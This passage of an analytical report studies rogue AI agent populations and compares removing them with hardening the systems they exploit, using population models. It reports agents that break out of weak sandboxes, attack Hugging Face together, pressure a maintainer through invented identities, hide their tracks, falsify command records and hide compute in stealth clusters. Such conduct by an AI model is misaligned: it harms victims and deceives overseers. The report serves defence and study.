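| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

All the models had access to the internet, so the differences suggest that the agent mattered a good deal. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules. That mistake cannot explain every case, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the information they needed.

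In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by inventing several identities and using them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve it. Criminals could try the same thing, so removing the agent would not make the project safe. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity, which suggests that blocking one account would have done little to stop it. The reused accounts again suggest that someone else was directing the agent.

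AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, three days after the behavior began.

The best strategy here depended on who was defending. AISI could stop the attempts completely by switching off the agents. The maintainer could not switch off agents running on somebody else's computers, and might not have known they were agents, so careful review was the only protection. Even when an invader is plainly a driver of the harm, most of its potential victims can only repair their own weaknesses.

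### Lax security or a warning of lost control

Vishal Misra and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who object to the word "rogue", blame the people who ran the tests. Misra also told Gulf News that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. OpenAI's analysis partly supports him. The company had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the improvised message boards grew out of that training.

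*The 'War Games' Problem* makes the related argument that software with a fixed objective will pursue every option its makers have not ruled out. This fits the AISI case fairly well, since AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people. It fits the OpenAI case less well because, according to METR, the instructions there allowed agents to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

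Other researchers see the same events as a warning that agents are becoming hard to control. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. When the attack began, 533 agents were on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. METR found that agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway. Some risked ruining their own test results by running experiments to get information for the others. This behavior would worry an operator who relies on agents to refuse such a project or to act separately, even if the sandbox had been excellent.

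These explanations of the incident are compatible. The agents would not have reached Hugging Face without the weak sandbox, and the same sandbox would probably have caused no trouble if the agents had been less persistent. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behavior and its developer's intentions) as of security. The disagreement is about whether competent security will still be enough as models improve.

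Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about runaway AI, take a position in between. The Indian Express reports that they were surprised by how poorly companies had implemented basic controls and by how good agents had become at exploiting weak environments. They do not see this as evidence that humans are losing control, because the agents were still pursuing assigned tasks and people could still intervene. They recommend better security where containment is weak and better alignment where objectives are badly specified. In their view, the case for slowing AI development becomes much stronger only if agents start to defeat serious attempts to control them.

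The most informative evidence would come from running several generations of models in both weak and strong sandboxes. If strong sandboxes stopped every model, including the newest, lax security would be a sufficient explanation. If each generation got out of strong sandboxes more often, the warning would be justified. So far, only parts of this experiment exist. AISI tested several models in one kind of environment. OpenAI tested different safeguards after the incident and found that its production software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and an attacker who runs the model can leave the safeguards out.

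The failed repair in July comes closest to a case of agents defeating a deliberate attempt at control. But it is a poor test, because the leaders of OpenAI's response had not understood the significance of the message board, and the repair left the agents connected to the service they had just compromised. An escape from the much stricter environment that OpenAI has since described would be far better evidence of lost control.

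Another kind of evidence is how agents behave when someone stops them or when their task no longer gives them a reason to continue. After Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent decided to wait for the service to recover, and another reported to the message board that its credential no longer worked. These few examples do not look like determined resistance. The concealment METR found was also aimed at the automated scorer, not human supervisors. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands, all of them small. The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never implemented. The agent in the AISI case deceived people, which is more troubling, though AISI cannot yet say when, or whether, it registered that those people were real.

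Training records could also help. OpenAI found that agents' probing of systems outside their task became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that the training had rewarded some of it. If developers can train agents out of this behavior and it does not return in another form, the problem is more manageable than the incident suggests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine such questions, including whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes.

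METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where explicitly noted. Investigators of other incidents may have even less information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

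On present evidence, poor security explains well why these incidents happened in 2026, but it is a less convincing reason to expect them to stop, because the agents quickly found flaws that the people responsible for the software had missed. Both readings give defenders outside the AI companies a reason to repair weaknesses. The warning, if correct, also gives them a reason to develop ways of removing agents in advance.

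### Where the analogy with ecology is weakest

Unlike grass seedlings that land on bare soil, agents adapt on purpose, and one that finds an opening can tell the others about it. About 20% of the agents on OpenAI's message board were taking part in the attack when one confirmed a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. The share then rose rapidly to more than 90%. Closing one opening therefore helps less than the ecological comparison suggests, because the agents may search for the next one together.

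This strengthens the case for removal over isolated repairs, but less so when the repairs are broad, such as disconnecting a whole service or requiring an intruder to defeat several independent safeguards. Agents can also adapt to removal, for example by creating spare accounts or hiding their activity, so slow removal may lose much of its advantage.

Developers can change or recall some agents, which ecologists cannot do with a species. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work using the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Being able to do this makes removal much more effective when the developer holds the only copies. Removal may still take more than one attempt, since on 29 July OpenAI found another version from the same family still running.

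Developers cannot recall a model this way if anyone can download its weights, and for now such models are the most likely to sustain a rogue population. Retraining can make the next version less inclined to break into systems, but it will not change the copies that other people already hold.

People build and own the computer systems that rogue agents exploit. This strengthens the case for repair, because one fix can protect many systems at once, whereas each meadow must be restored separately. For example, OpenAI reported the flaws in the package store to its maker, JFrog, and worked with the company to check the patches, which can protect other organisations that run the same software. People can also hold owners responsible for the condition of their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for harm that their agents cause, partly because this would encourage investment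 in controls.

Repair can also be difficult when the weaknesses have different owners. In the Hugging Face case, they belonged to OpenAI, JFrog, Hugging Face, individual users who had exposed their credentials, and a cloud provider's customer who had left an application open. None of them could have repaired every weakness. Gulf News adds that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software. Repair is therefore most attractive where one organisation controls the weakness, or where a supplier can correct it for everyone.

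Computer networks also have no natural state to return to. Ecologists working on a damaged savanna can look for an undamaged remnant to use as a guide. The obvious equivalent for a network is the latest backup from before the attack, which probably contains the weakness that let the agents in. This is a reason to improve the network rather than only remove the agents and put everything back as it was.

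It also means that restoration takes more work to maintain. A recovered plant community may keep some invaders out by itself, as the undisturbed Australian grassland seemed to do with the daisy, but software needs continual attention to stay secure because, as OpenAI notes, ordinary changes can accidentally open new gaps. Defenders also have to decide what counts as recovery. A sensible minimum is that services work, every exposed key has been replaced, and attempts to get in through the old opening fail.

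## Comparing the two strategies with a population model

A diagnosis can favour removal or repair without showing how much of either would be enough. The population model in *Ecology of AI Agents*, published in October 2026 by Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka of Harvard University and NTT Research, expresses both in the same units. Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy theory and don't offer it as a precise forecast. It can show which quantities matter and how the strategies interact, but not how large a real outbreak would become.

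The population size, N, is the number of running agents that can help add others. A copied file of weights does not count, and a controlling agent and its helpers count as one if they act as one system. Shutting down ten helpers may therefore leave N unchanged. N can grow when new agents are started or when AI systems that are already running are recruited.

### Agents that work alone

In the simplest version, every agent tries to add others by itself. An attempt lasts an interval of average length τ and succeeds with probability p, and a success adds κ agents on average. (Four chances that each add one agent, as in the earlier example, have the same expected result as one chance that adds four.) Over the interval the population gains κpN agents and loses μN, so the expected change is:

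change in N per interval = N(κp − μ)

If the other quantities stay constant, the population after t intervals is N(0)e^((κp − μ)t). As before, it grows only if p exceeds μ/κ, regardless of its size.

If 10% of their attempts succeed, the agents with four chances a week and a weekly loss rate of 20% grow at a rate of 4 × 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.20 a week, so their population doubles about every three and a half weeks. Defenders can stop the growth either by doubling the loss rate to 40% or by halving the success rate to 5%. The strategies differ once defenders go further. If perfect hardening reduced the success rate to zero, the existing agents would still disappear only at the old loss rate, and 1,000 of them would take about 35 weeks to fall to one. A higher loss rate clears them faster, but the population can grow again if defenders cut back on removal, because the weaknesses are still there.

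A single cull, which reduces N without changing p, κ or μ, only sets the population back temporarily. If defenders remove 99% of the agents, the survivors restore the population in 6.6 doublings. That takes 23 weeks at the growth rate above, or less than seven hours if the population doubles every hour.

Luck matters when very few agents survive a cull. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, simulated agents that independently start other agents. When each agent made eight attempts and left 1.1 successors on average, only 21% of the populations reached 100,000 agents, because most family lines died out early by chance. At that rate, a cull that leaves one agent would succeed about 79% of the time. A cull that leaves ten would succeed about 9% of the time, since all ten lines have to die out.

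### Agents that cooperate

The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries, so a model of agents working alone may underestimate how fast a large population grows. In the cooperative version, all N agents work on one attempt, and its probability of success, p(N), increases with N. A success might give every agent a way into a network, so it adds κN agents. The expected change in N per interval becomes N[κp(N) − μ].

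Crawley and Tanaka derive p(N) by treating the attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions, in which each level is one more step towards a working new agent. They assume that each small increase in the search depth, d, resolves the same share of the cases that would otherwise fail. The chance of failure then falls exponentially with depth:

1 − p = (1 − p₀)e^(−ρ(d − d₀))

Here p₀ is the success rate at a depth d₀ that researchers have already tested, and ρ measures how much extra depth helps. Depth is expensive, however. If every step leads to B possible next steps on average, searching one level deeper takes about B times as much work. The depth that an amount of work C can reach therefore grows only with its logarithm:

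d − d₀ = ln(C/C₀) / ln B

Crawley and Tanaka also assume that the agents divide the search efficiently, which makes the useful work proportional to the number of agents. Replacing C/C₀ with N/N₀, where N₀ is the size of the tested population, gives:

1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β), where β = ρ/ln B

They call β the collaboration gain. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

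The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ. Solving for N gives the critical population size, N*:

N* = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

The formula applies only if κ is greater than μ. A population smaller than N* shrinks and a larger one grows. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

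In the paper's main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, and their joint attempts succeed 10% of the time (N₀ = 16, p₀ = 0.10). The population needs a 20% success rate to hold steady (μ/κ = 0.20), so it shrinks in the laboratory. With β = 0.035, each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. The chance of failure therefore falls from 90% to 80% after about 4.9 doublings, at a critical population size of about 463. The laboratory could conclude that the agents are harmless even though a population of 500 would grow.

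### How far each strategy moves the critical size

The table shows how the critical population size changes when the formula uses other values. Only the figure of 463 comes from the paper, and the rest are new calculations, rounded.

| Change to the example | β = 0.025 | β = 0.035 | β = 0.069 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,780 | 463 | 88 |
| p₀ falls by a tenth, to 0.09 | 2,770 | 635 | 104 |
| μ rises by a tenth | 4,900 | 955 | 127 |
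| p₀ halves, to 0.05 | 15,500 | 2,170 | 193 |
| μ doubles or κ halves | 177 million | 1.7 million | 5,700 |

The outer columns use the lowest and highest values of β that Crawley and Tanaka fitted to OpenAI's results on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities. Each fit uses only three group sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents), and Crawley and Tanaka treat it as a consistency check, not a measurement. The critical size varies twentyfold across this range of β alone.

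In every column, changing the loss rate has a larger effect than changing p₀ by the same proportion. This is partly due to the starting values. Doubling μ raises the success rate the agents need from 20% to 40%, while halving p₀ lowers the rate they achieve by only five percentage points.

The comparison also depends on what the hardening does. Halving only p₀ describes a repair that makes openings harder to find, which a larger population can overcome by searching harder. If defenders close half of the openings completely, more searching won't help with those, and p(N) halves at every population size. This has the same effect as halving κ, so the critical size rises to 1.7 million instead of 2,170.

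Hardening can also slow the agents down. If defenders shut down the same share of agents each day, doubling the length of an attempt roughly doubles μ, the losses per attempt, even if defenders get no better at finding agents. A repair that only delays intruders may therefore help more than a test of their final success rate would suggest.

The formula probably understates what thorough hardening can achieve, because it assumes that p(N) approaches 100% as the population grows. If defenders could keep the success rate of attempts at or below 15%, however many agents there are, no population in the example could reach the 20% success rate it needs. Removal can also prevent growth at every population size, but only by raising μ to at least κ, a fivefold increase in the example.

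Agents may cooperate less effectively than the basic model assumes, and Crawley and Tanaka calculate three alternatives with β = 0.035. If agents duplicate some of each other's work, so that doubling the population multiplies the useful work by only about 1.65, the critical size rises from 463 to 1,714. If a bottleneck such as a shared communication channel limits the total useful work, the critical size is about 550, and a population with β below about 0.026 cannot grow at any size. If crowding makes large groups less productive, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents, and shrinks towards 2,610 if it exceeds that. Agents could escape this last limit by splitting into independent groups.

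### One-off culls when agents depend on each other

A cull can have a lasting effect if the agents need each other. If the critical size is 463, a population of 1,000 regrows after defenders cut it to 500 but dies out if they cut it to 400. The earlier defenders act, the smaller the share they have to remove, which is 23% of a population of 600, 54% of 1,000 and 95% of 10,000.

Ecologists have used this effect against insects. Liebhold and Bascompte (2003), in *The Allee effect, stochastic dynamics and the eradication of alien species*, fitted a model to historical data on isolated populations of gypsy moths. In their simulations, treatments that killed more than 80% of the moths easily eradicated populations that were initially fairly small. Suckling and Tobin point out that managers facing such a threshold can avoid the expense of killing the last individuals.

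However, a population near its critical size changes slowly. If κ = 1 and μ = 0.20, 500 survivors take about 83 intervals to get back to 1,000, and 400 survivors take about 110 intervals to fall to 16. Cutting the population to 100 instead of 400 shortens the decline to about 27 intervals. The remaining agents can still do harm during the decline and may become more capable, so it makes sense to aim well below the estimated critical size.

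Hardening reduces the share of agents that a cull must remove. To bring a population of 5,000 below the critical size, defenders must remove 91% of it when the critical size is 463, but only 57% once they have halved p₀ and raised the critical size to 2,170. Tobin, Berec and Liebhold (2011), in *Exploiting Allee effects for managing biological invasions*, recommend the same approach for invasive species, using tactics that strengthen an existing threshold or create a new one. Blackwood, Berec and colleagues (2012), in *Bioeconomic synergy between tactics for insect eradication*, study the economics of combining such tactics with culling.

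Combining tactics can also backfire. Suckling and Tobin warn that some combinations are less effective than the separate tactics would suggest. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) constructs an extreme case in which either of two sets of rules alone would eliminate a population of AI agents, but alternating between them makes it grow. Defenders should therefore estimate a combination's effect directly, since adding up the separate effects can be misleading.

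Chance makes the critical size less certain, because the equation describes the average outcome but a joint attempt succeeds or fails for every agent at once. At the break-even point with κ = 1 and μ = 0.20, the population grows by 80% in one interval out of five and shrinks by 20% in the other four. The average change is zero, yet one success and four failures leave only 74% of the agents (1.8 × 0.8⁴). For a typical population to grow, the success rate has to exceed about 28%, which raises the critical size from 463 to about 7,800. *Pushed beyond the brink* (Roth and Schreiber, 2014) analyses the general problem of how fluctuating conditions and Allee effects together determine whether a population persists.

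### A steady supply of new agents

A rogue population may also receive agents from outside, for example because criminals keep releasing them or because they keep escaping from a developer. Suppose I new agents arrive in each interval and p is constant. The expected change is then N(κp − μ) + I. If κp is less than μ, the population can't sustain itself, but the arrivals hold it at a standing size:

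standing population = I / (μ − κp)

Cadotte uses an equation of the same form and stresses that defenders must count new arrivals as well as check that existing agents are dying out. In the following illustration, ten agents arrive per interval and the loss rate is 0.20. In the first case, existing agents add few others (κp = 0.04), and in the second, they add almost enough to replace those lost (κp = 0.18).

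| Action | Standing population, κp = 0.04 | Standing population, κp = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 500 |
| Raise the loss rate to 0.25 | 48 | 143 |
| Halve p | 56 | 91 |
| Halve both p and the arrivals | 28 | 45 |

Removal works better in the first case and hardening in the second. Raising μ by 0.05 has the same effect as lowering κp by 0.05, so the better strategy is whichever can change its parameter more with the same resources. Halving p lowers κp by only 0.02 in the first case but by 0.09 in the second. If hardening also halves the number of arrivals, perhaps because new agents come in through the same weakness, it works better in both cases.

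Stopping an agent from arriving is also valuable because it prevents that agent's descendants. Over time, each arrival and its descendants add up to 1/(μ − κp) agent-intervals, where one agent-interval is one agent running for one interval. The total is about 6 in the first case and 50 in the second.

Removing agents once has no lasting effect on a standing population of this kind. Even if defenders remove every agent, the population gets halfway back to its old size in about 4 intervals in the first case and 35 in the second. Cadotte shows that if the source keeps growing, the rogue population eventually grows at the same rate as the source, even though each rogue agent leaves fewer than one successor on average. Removal can then keep the population smaller than it would otherwise be but cannot stop it from growing.

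New arrivals are particularly dangerous when agents cooperate, because they can push a population past its critical size. In the example with a critical size of 463, κ = 1 and μ = 0.20, a population below that size has a net loss of at most about 4.9 agents per interval. Five new arrivals in every interval will therefore eventually push the population past the critical size, even if it starts at zero. If defenders halve p₀, this takes about 23 arrivals per interval.

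### Harm from attackers who take the agents' place

Suppose removing the agents would prevent 54 units of harm if nobody replaced them. If other attackers take up 70% of the openings the agents leave, and do as much harm in each as the agents did, they cause 37.8 units of harm. Removal then produces a net reduction of only 16.2 units.

The replacement rate ranges from 0% for a pure driver to 100% for a pure passenger. Suppose a repair costs the same as removal and would prevent 30 units of harm, whoever the attacker is. The repair prevents more harm than removal at a 70% replacement rate, but removal prevents more if the rate is below about 44%.

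If the replacements do half as much harm per opening as the agents removed, removal has a net gain of 35.1 units and again beats repair. If they do one and a half times as much, removal leaves the victims 2.7 units worse off than before. Repair can also divert attackers, towards other people's unrepaired systems. If a fifth of the 30 units of harm moved elsewhere, the true gain would be 24 units, though an organisation that counts only its own losses would not notice the difference.

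### Finite resources, evasion and missing measurements

The basic model assumes that agents never run short of computers, credentials or AI systems to recruit. In practice κ would probably fall as the agents used up the easy targets, and growth would level off. Crawley and Tanaka suggest making κ depend on N. This change would favour repair more than the basic equation does, because cleared machines become targets again unless defenders also secure them.

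In Takashita's simulations, a population in which each agent left two successors on average escaped about 90% of the time, but capping total agent activations at 4,096 contained it in every trial. Nobody can impose such a cap on agents outside their control, though a shortage of suitable hardware might have a similar effect.

The model also applies the same loss rate to every agent, but some are likely to be better hidden. Cadotte compares removal with an antimicrobial treatment that kills the susceptible germs and leaves resistant ones to multiply. Suppose κp is 0.20 and defenders remove 40% of 900 visible agents per interval but only 10% of 100 hidden ones. The average loss rate is 37%, so the population would die out under the basic equation. Tracking the two groups separately shows the population falling to about 390 after ten intervals, then returning to 1,000 after 23, when almost all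 the agents are hidden ones. Practical obstacles to finding agents could therefore matter more than the average loss rate suggests. Halving p would stop the hidden agents from increasing, though agents may also find ways around a repair.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real rogue population, and this is the largest gap. The experiments by Air and colleagues provide the nearest figures for p and τ, but they show why p can't simply be set to the break-in rate. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. It mostly failed while transferring the weights and setting up the copy.

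The duration of an attempt is even less certain. Suppose defenders find and stop half of the agents within ten days, and each successful attempt adds one agent. If an attempt takes an hour, as copying did in the laboratory, the population loses about 0.3% of its agents in that time and grows if more than 0.3% of attempts succeed. If finding a suitable machine makes an attempt take ten days, more than 50% of attempts must succeed for the population to grow. Of the models that Air and colleagues tested, almost all that ever succeeded exceed the lower rate, but only Claude Opus 4.6 exceeds the higher one.

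Results from one network may not apply to another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models rogue behaviour as an infection that spreads between agents, which resembles the recruitment of existing AI systems in Crawley and Tanaka's model. The paper concludes that researchers have to estimate the rate of spread for each deployment rather than infer it from tests of a single step, because limited capacity, repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold.

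Measuring p(N) would require letting groups of different sizes try to set up working agents in a closed environment. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to do this with gradually larger groups before deploying agents in numbers nobody has tested. They note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for groups of up to 16. Other researchers tested up to 1,024 agents on reproducing software and found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, but this doesn't establish that hacking follows the same pattern.

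Defenders can collect the other figures during incidents. Recording when each agent started and stopped would give the loss rate, particularly if investigators report hidden agents separately. Tracing where each agent came from would distinguish arrivals from growth within the population and show how many new agents a successful attempt adds. To measure replacement, researchers could set up decoy machines with the same opening, clear the agents from all of them, repair only half, and record who breaks in afterwards.

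## Finding and removing rogue agents

To remove a rogue population, defenders have to detect the agents, find out which model they use and where it runs, cut off their models and accounts, clean or seize their machines, and check for survivors. One organisation can rarely do all of this. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that an organisation can act on every agent in a system it governs, but that the open internet has no central authority that can do this. Removing agents there requires help from developers, cloud companies, network operators, machine owners and police in several countries.

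### Detecting the agents

A developer can most easily detect agents on its own servers, because it has records of what they wrote and did. Even then, the victim may notice first. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026. Three days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI detected the activity that led it to its own agents.

Developers have no such records when agents run on copied or openly published weights. In three cases that became public in October and November 2026, outsiders found AI agents because the people behind them had been careless. Symantec caught one agent when the agent's operators sent their full instructions to a decoy they mistook for a real AI model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that Malbear Labs found another during a routine search for exposed folders, where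 its operator had left more than 70 session transcripts unprotected. That agent had spent more than two weeks attacking a telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used the company's data centre. In The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, the security researcher Snorre Fagerland describes finding about two dozen malicious operations through exposed copies of Cairn, a program for solving problems with AI. Little can be inferred from these cases about how many better-hidden agents exist.

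The owner of a hijacked machine might notice heavy processor use, an unexpected bill or unfamiliar network traffic. Intruders try to prevent this. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a script that reached Symantec's decoy a day after the agent's instructions did. The script looked for the folders of a program that streams video from cameras and hid a cryptocurrency miner there in a file called ".trace". It also erased logs, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Many owners of cameras and television boxes would never check for signs of an intrusion.

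Network operators can sometimes detect infections that owners miss, because they can observe many infected machines contacting the same server. They usually can't tell from this traffic whether an AI model is directing the machines, or which model it is.

### Tracing the model and its host

Defenders who can identify the model know whom to ask for help, but a hacker may use more than one model. The most prolific hacker Fagerland observed appeared to use both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, so Anthropic alone might not have been able to end the campaign. Fagerland estimated that the hacker paid about $50 in model fees per successful break-in, which suggests that replacing a blocked account would be cheap.

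The model, the agent's tools and the apparent source of an attack may also be on different machines. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes how Chinese state hackers routed attacks through hijacked home and small-office routers in the United States to hide the attacks' origin. If rogue agents did the same, blocking the visible address would cut off an innocent router owner and leave the agents running.

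Once defenders know where a machine is, they need someone with authority over it. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account, but it first has to believe the report, and the customer may be helping the agents. Police generally have no powers outside their own country. When police took down the Emotet botnet in 2021, the FBI contacted more than 20 American hosting companies about compromised IP addresses and authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of others, according to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Some of the machines could have stayed in use until the slowest of these organisations acted.

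### The dispute over hidden clusters

In its 2024 threat model, METR argued that rogue agents with money could spread the processors they run on over many small hidden sites, which it called stealth clusters. Authorities would find it impractical to locate most of these sites, METR argued.

The agents would not need superhuman abilities to do this. They could order hardware through intermediaries, set up a company that looks like an AI start-up, or pay people to buy graphics cards in shops. A small cluster can run in an ordinary office, and some data-centre operators may ask few questions. If one country tightened its rules, the agents could buy in another. They could divide themselves into groups with different suppliers and security methods, so finding one would not expose the others.

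*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives some support to this view. It studies developers who try to hide the training of large models from regulators. The largest data centres cannot be hidden because they are visible in satellite images and use so much power. But if a developer split the hardware into sites no more powerful than 16 H100s each, Rahman expects that heat and electricity use would not reveal them. Authorities would have to monitor networks and inspect buildings, and might still be unable to prove that a site belonged to the hidden operation. Rogue agents could be harder to trace through their network traffic, because separate copies of a model do not need to exchange the large amounts of data that training requires.

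One reply is that larger operations are easier to detect. More agents commit more crimes, make more payments and deal with more outsiders, and any of these could attract investigators. Defenders may also be able to block purchases of computing power, for example by making sellers check their customers' identities, even if they cannot prevent the crimes that fund those purchases. Rahman's recommendations, which include tracking chips, investigating payments and encouraging whistleblowers, would help.

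Both sides could be right, because discovering an operation is much easier than finding all of it. Suppose a population of rogue agents runs on 10,000 H100s at 625 sites, and investigators have a 1% chance of finding any given site in a month. They would find about six sites in the first month, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%. If no discovery led to another and the agents added no new sites, 89% of the sites would still be running after a year. If each discovery led to ten more sites, about a quarter would remain. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the sites share suppliers, bank accounts or communication channels that investigators can follow.

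Staying hidden also limits which models the agents can use. A model with five terabytes of weights would need at least 63 H100s just to hold them in memory, so the agents would have to connect several small sites or risk detection by running a larger one. The models that replicated in the experiment by Air and colleagues needed only one or two processors, and METR's argument is more convincing for models this small. Blocking purchases would not stop agents that steal computing power, as the one Symantec caught was designed to do.

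*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further than METR, claiming that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably. This seems too strong. Shutdowns still make agents lose machines faster, and agents that have to keep replacing machines have fewer to use for anything else. Defenders may be able to keep a hidden population small even if they cannot eliminate it.

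### Cutting off models and accounts

What defenders can switch off depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers, under its own control | The developer | Other versions of the model, stolen credentials |
| The developer's servers, through a customer's account | The developer | The customer's other accounts, models from other companies |
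| A server that its owner left open | The owner or hosting company | Other open servers |
| Rented hardware, from copied or open weights | The cloud company, or police with a court order | The weights, copies on other hardware |
| Hijacked hardware, from copied or open weights | The owner, or police with a court order | The weights, other copies, the original weakness |

A developer can stop its own agents quickly once it decides to, but it needs a complete list of them, as OpenAI's discovery of another version still running shows. Abuse by customers can take longer to notice. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a man known as "bandcampro" who used Google's Gemini in more than 200 sessions over about a month. In a file that Gemini loaded at the start of every session, he claimed to be an authorised security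 tester and told it to leave out its safety warnings.

An agent that uses other people's AI servers avoids this kind of control, because its operators have no account of their own for a provider to ban. The provider can cancel a stolen key, and the owner of an exposed server can set a password, but the agent can then look for another key or server.

If agents run on copied or open weights, defenders can delete individual copies but cannot withdraw the model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) found that a worm in an isolated laboratory network also did not depend on any one agent. Individual agents often failed to break into a machine, but other copies could keep trying until an attack worked.

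Cutting off an agent's access may only contain it, which stops it from acting or spreading but may not destroy it. Defenders also need to neutralize contained agents, which means making sure they cannot restart when containment is lifted. If a cloud company suspends a server and later returns it to the customer with the same files, the agents may resume running.

The files needed to restore an operation can be very small. Bandcampro controlled eight computers at a dental clinic, and the instructions for his operation were in three text files totalling about 5 KB. When security software started blocking the operation's connections, he told Gemini to study the migration guide. Gemini set up a control server on a new machine in six minutes and fixed several faults without his help. Moving such a small network is much easier than rebuilding a large one, but this case shows that shutting down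 a server achieves little if the instructions survive and a model is available to carry them out.

Shutting down a server too soon can also destroy evidence. Bandcampro's server kept its data only in memory, so investigators would have needed to copy the memory before turning the server off. But the longer investigators take, the more time the agents have to notice and prepare. The best compromise is probably to collect evidence quietly, then cut off every known model, account and server at about the same time.

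### What malware takedowns achieved

Nobody has published an account of removing a self-sustaining rogue AI population. The closest record is of removing malware, particularly botnets, which are remotely controlled networks of hijacked devices. Rogue agents might take a similar form. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet within 6 to 12 months.

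| Operation | Machines affected | Did it close the way in? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, January 2021 | About 1.6 million worldwide | No | It returned after nine and a half months |
| Exchange web shells, April 2021 | Hundreds of US servers | No | No rebound figure published with the operation |
| KV-botnet, December 2023 | Hundreds of US routers | Only until the router restarted | Its operators tried to retake routers within days, but its main part stayed down |
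| Operation Masquerade, April 2026 | Routers in more than 23 US states | Yes, unless the owner undid the change | No rebound figure published with the operation |
| PoeLLM, 2026 | More than 3,400 servers | No | New infections continued |

Emotet spread through email attachments and links, and its operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how authorities in eight countries jointly took control of its infrastructure. Police replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a file of their own, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators but did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed. According to ThreatDown's *TrickBot helps Emotet come back from the dead*, the update would also remove Emotet itself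 on a set date.

Emotet came back on 14 November 2021. cyber.wtf (2021) first saw the new version arriving through Trickbot, a separate botnet that had long worked with Emotet. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who believed that the criminals behind the Conti ransomware had encouraged the return. Police had removed Emotet from the infected computers, but Trickbot could still spread it and customers still wanted it.

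The botnet recovered slowly. *Emotet Redux* (2022), from Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries between November 2021 and early March 2022. That was about 8% of the earlier total, though the earlier count covered a longer period. The number of new infected machines did not start to grow substantially until January, two months after the control servers came back. The takedown therefore gave victims most of a year's respite, a substantial benefit even though Emotet could still spread by email.

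The 2021 operation on Microsoft Exchange, a program for running email servers, had a narrower aim. Several hacking groups had used flaws in Exchange to install web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. Owners removed thousands of these, but hundreds remained at the end of March. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* explains that the FBI copied one group's remaining web shells, then used the shells to order the servers to delete them. The FBI reported removing them from as many systems as it could.

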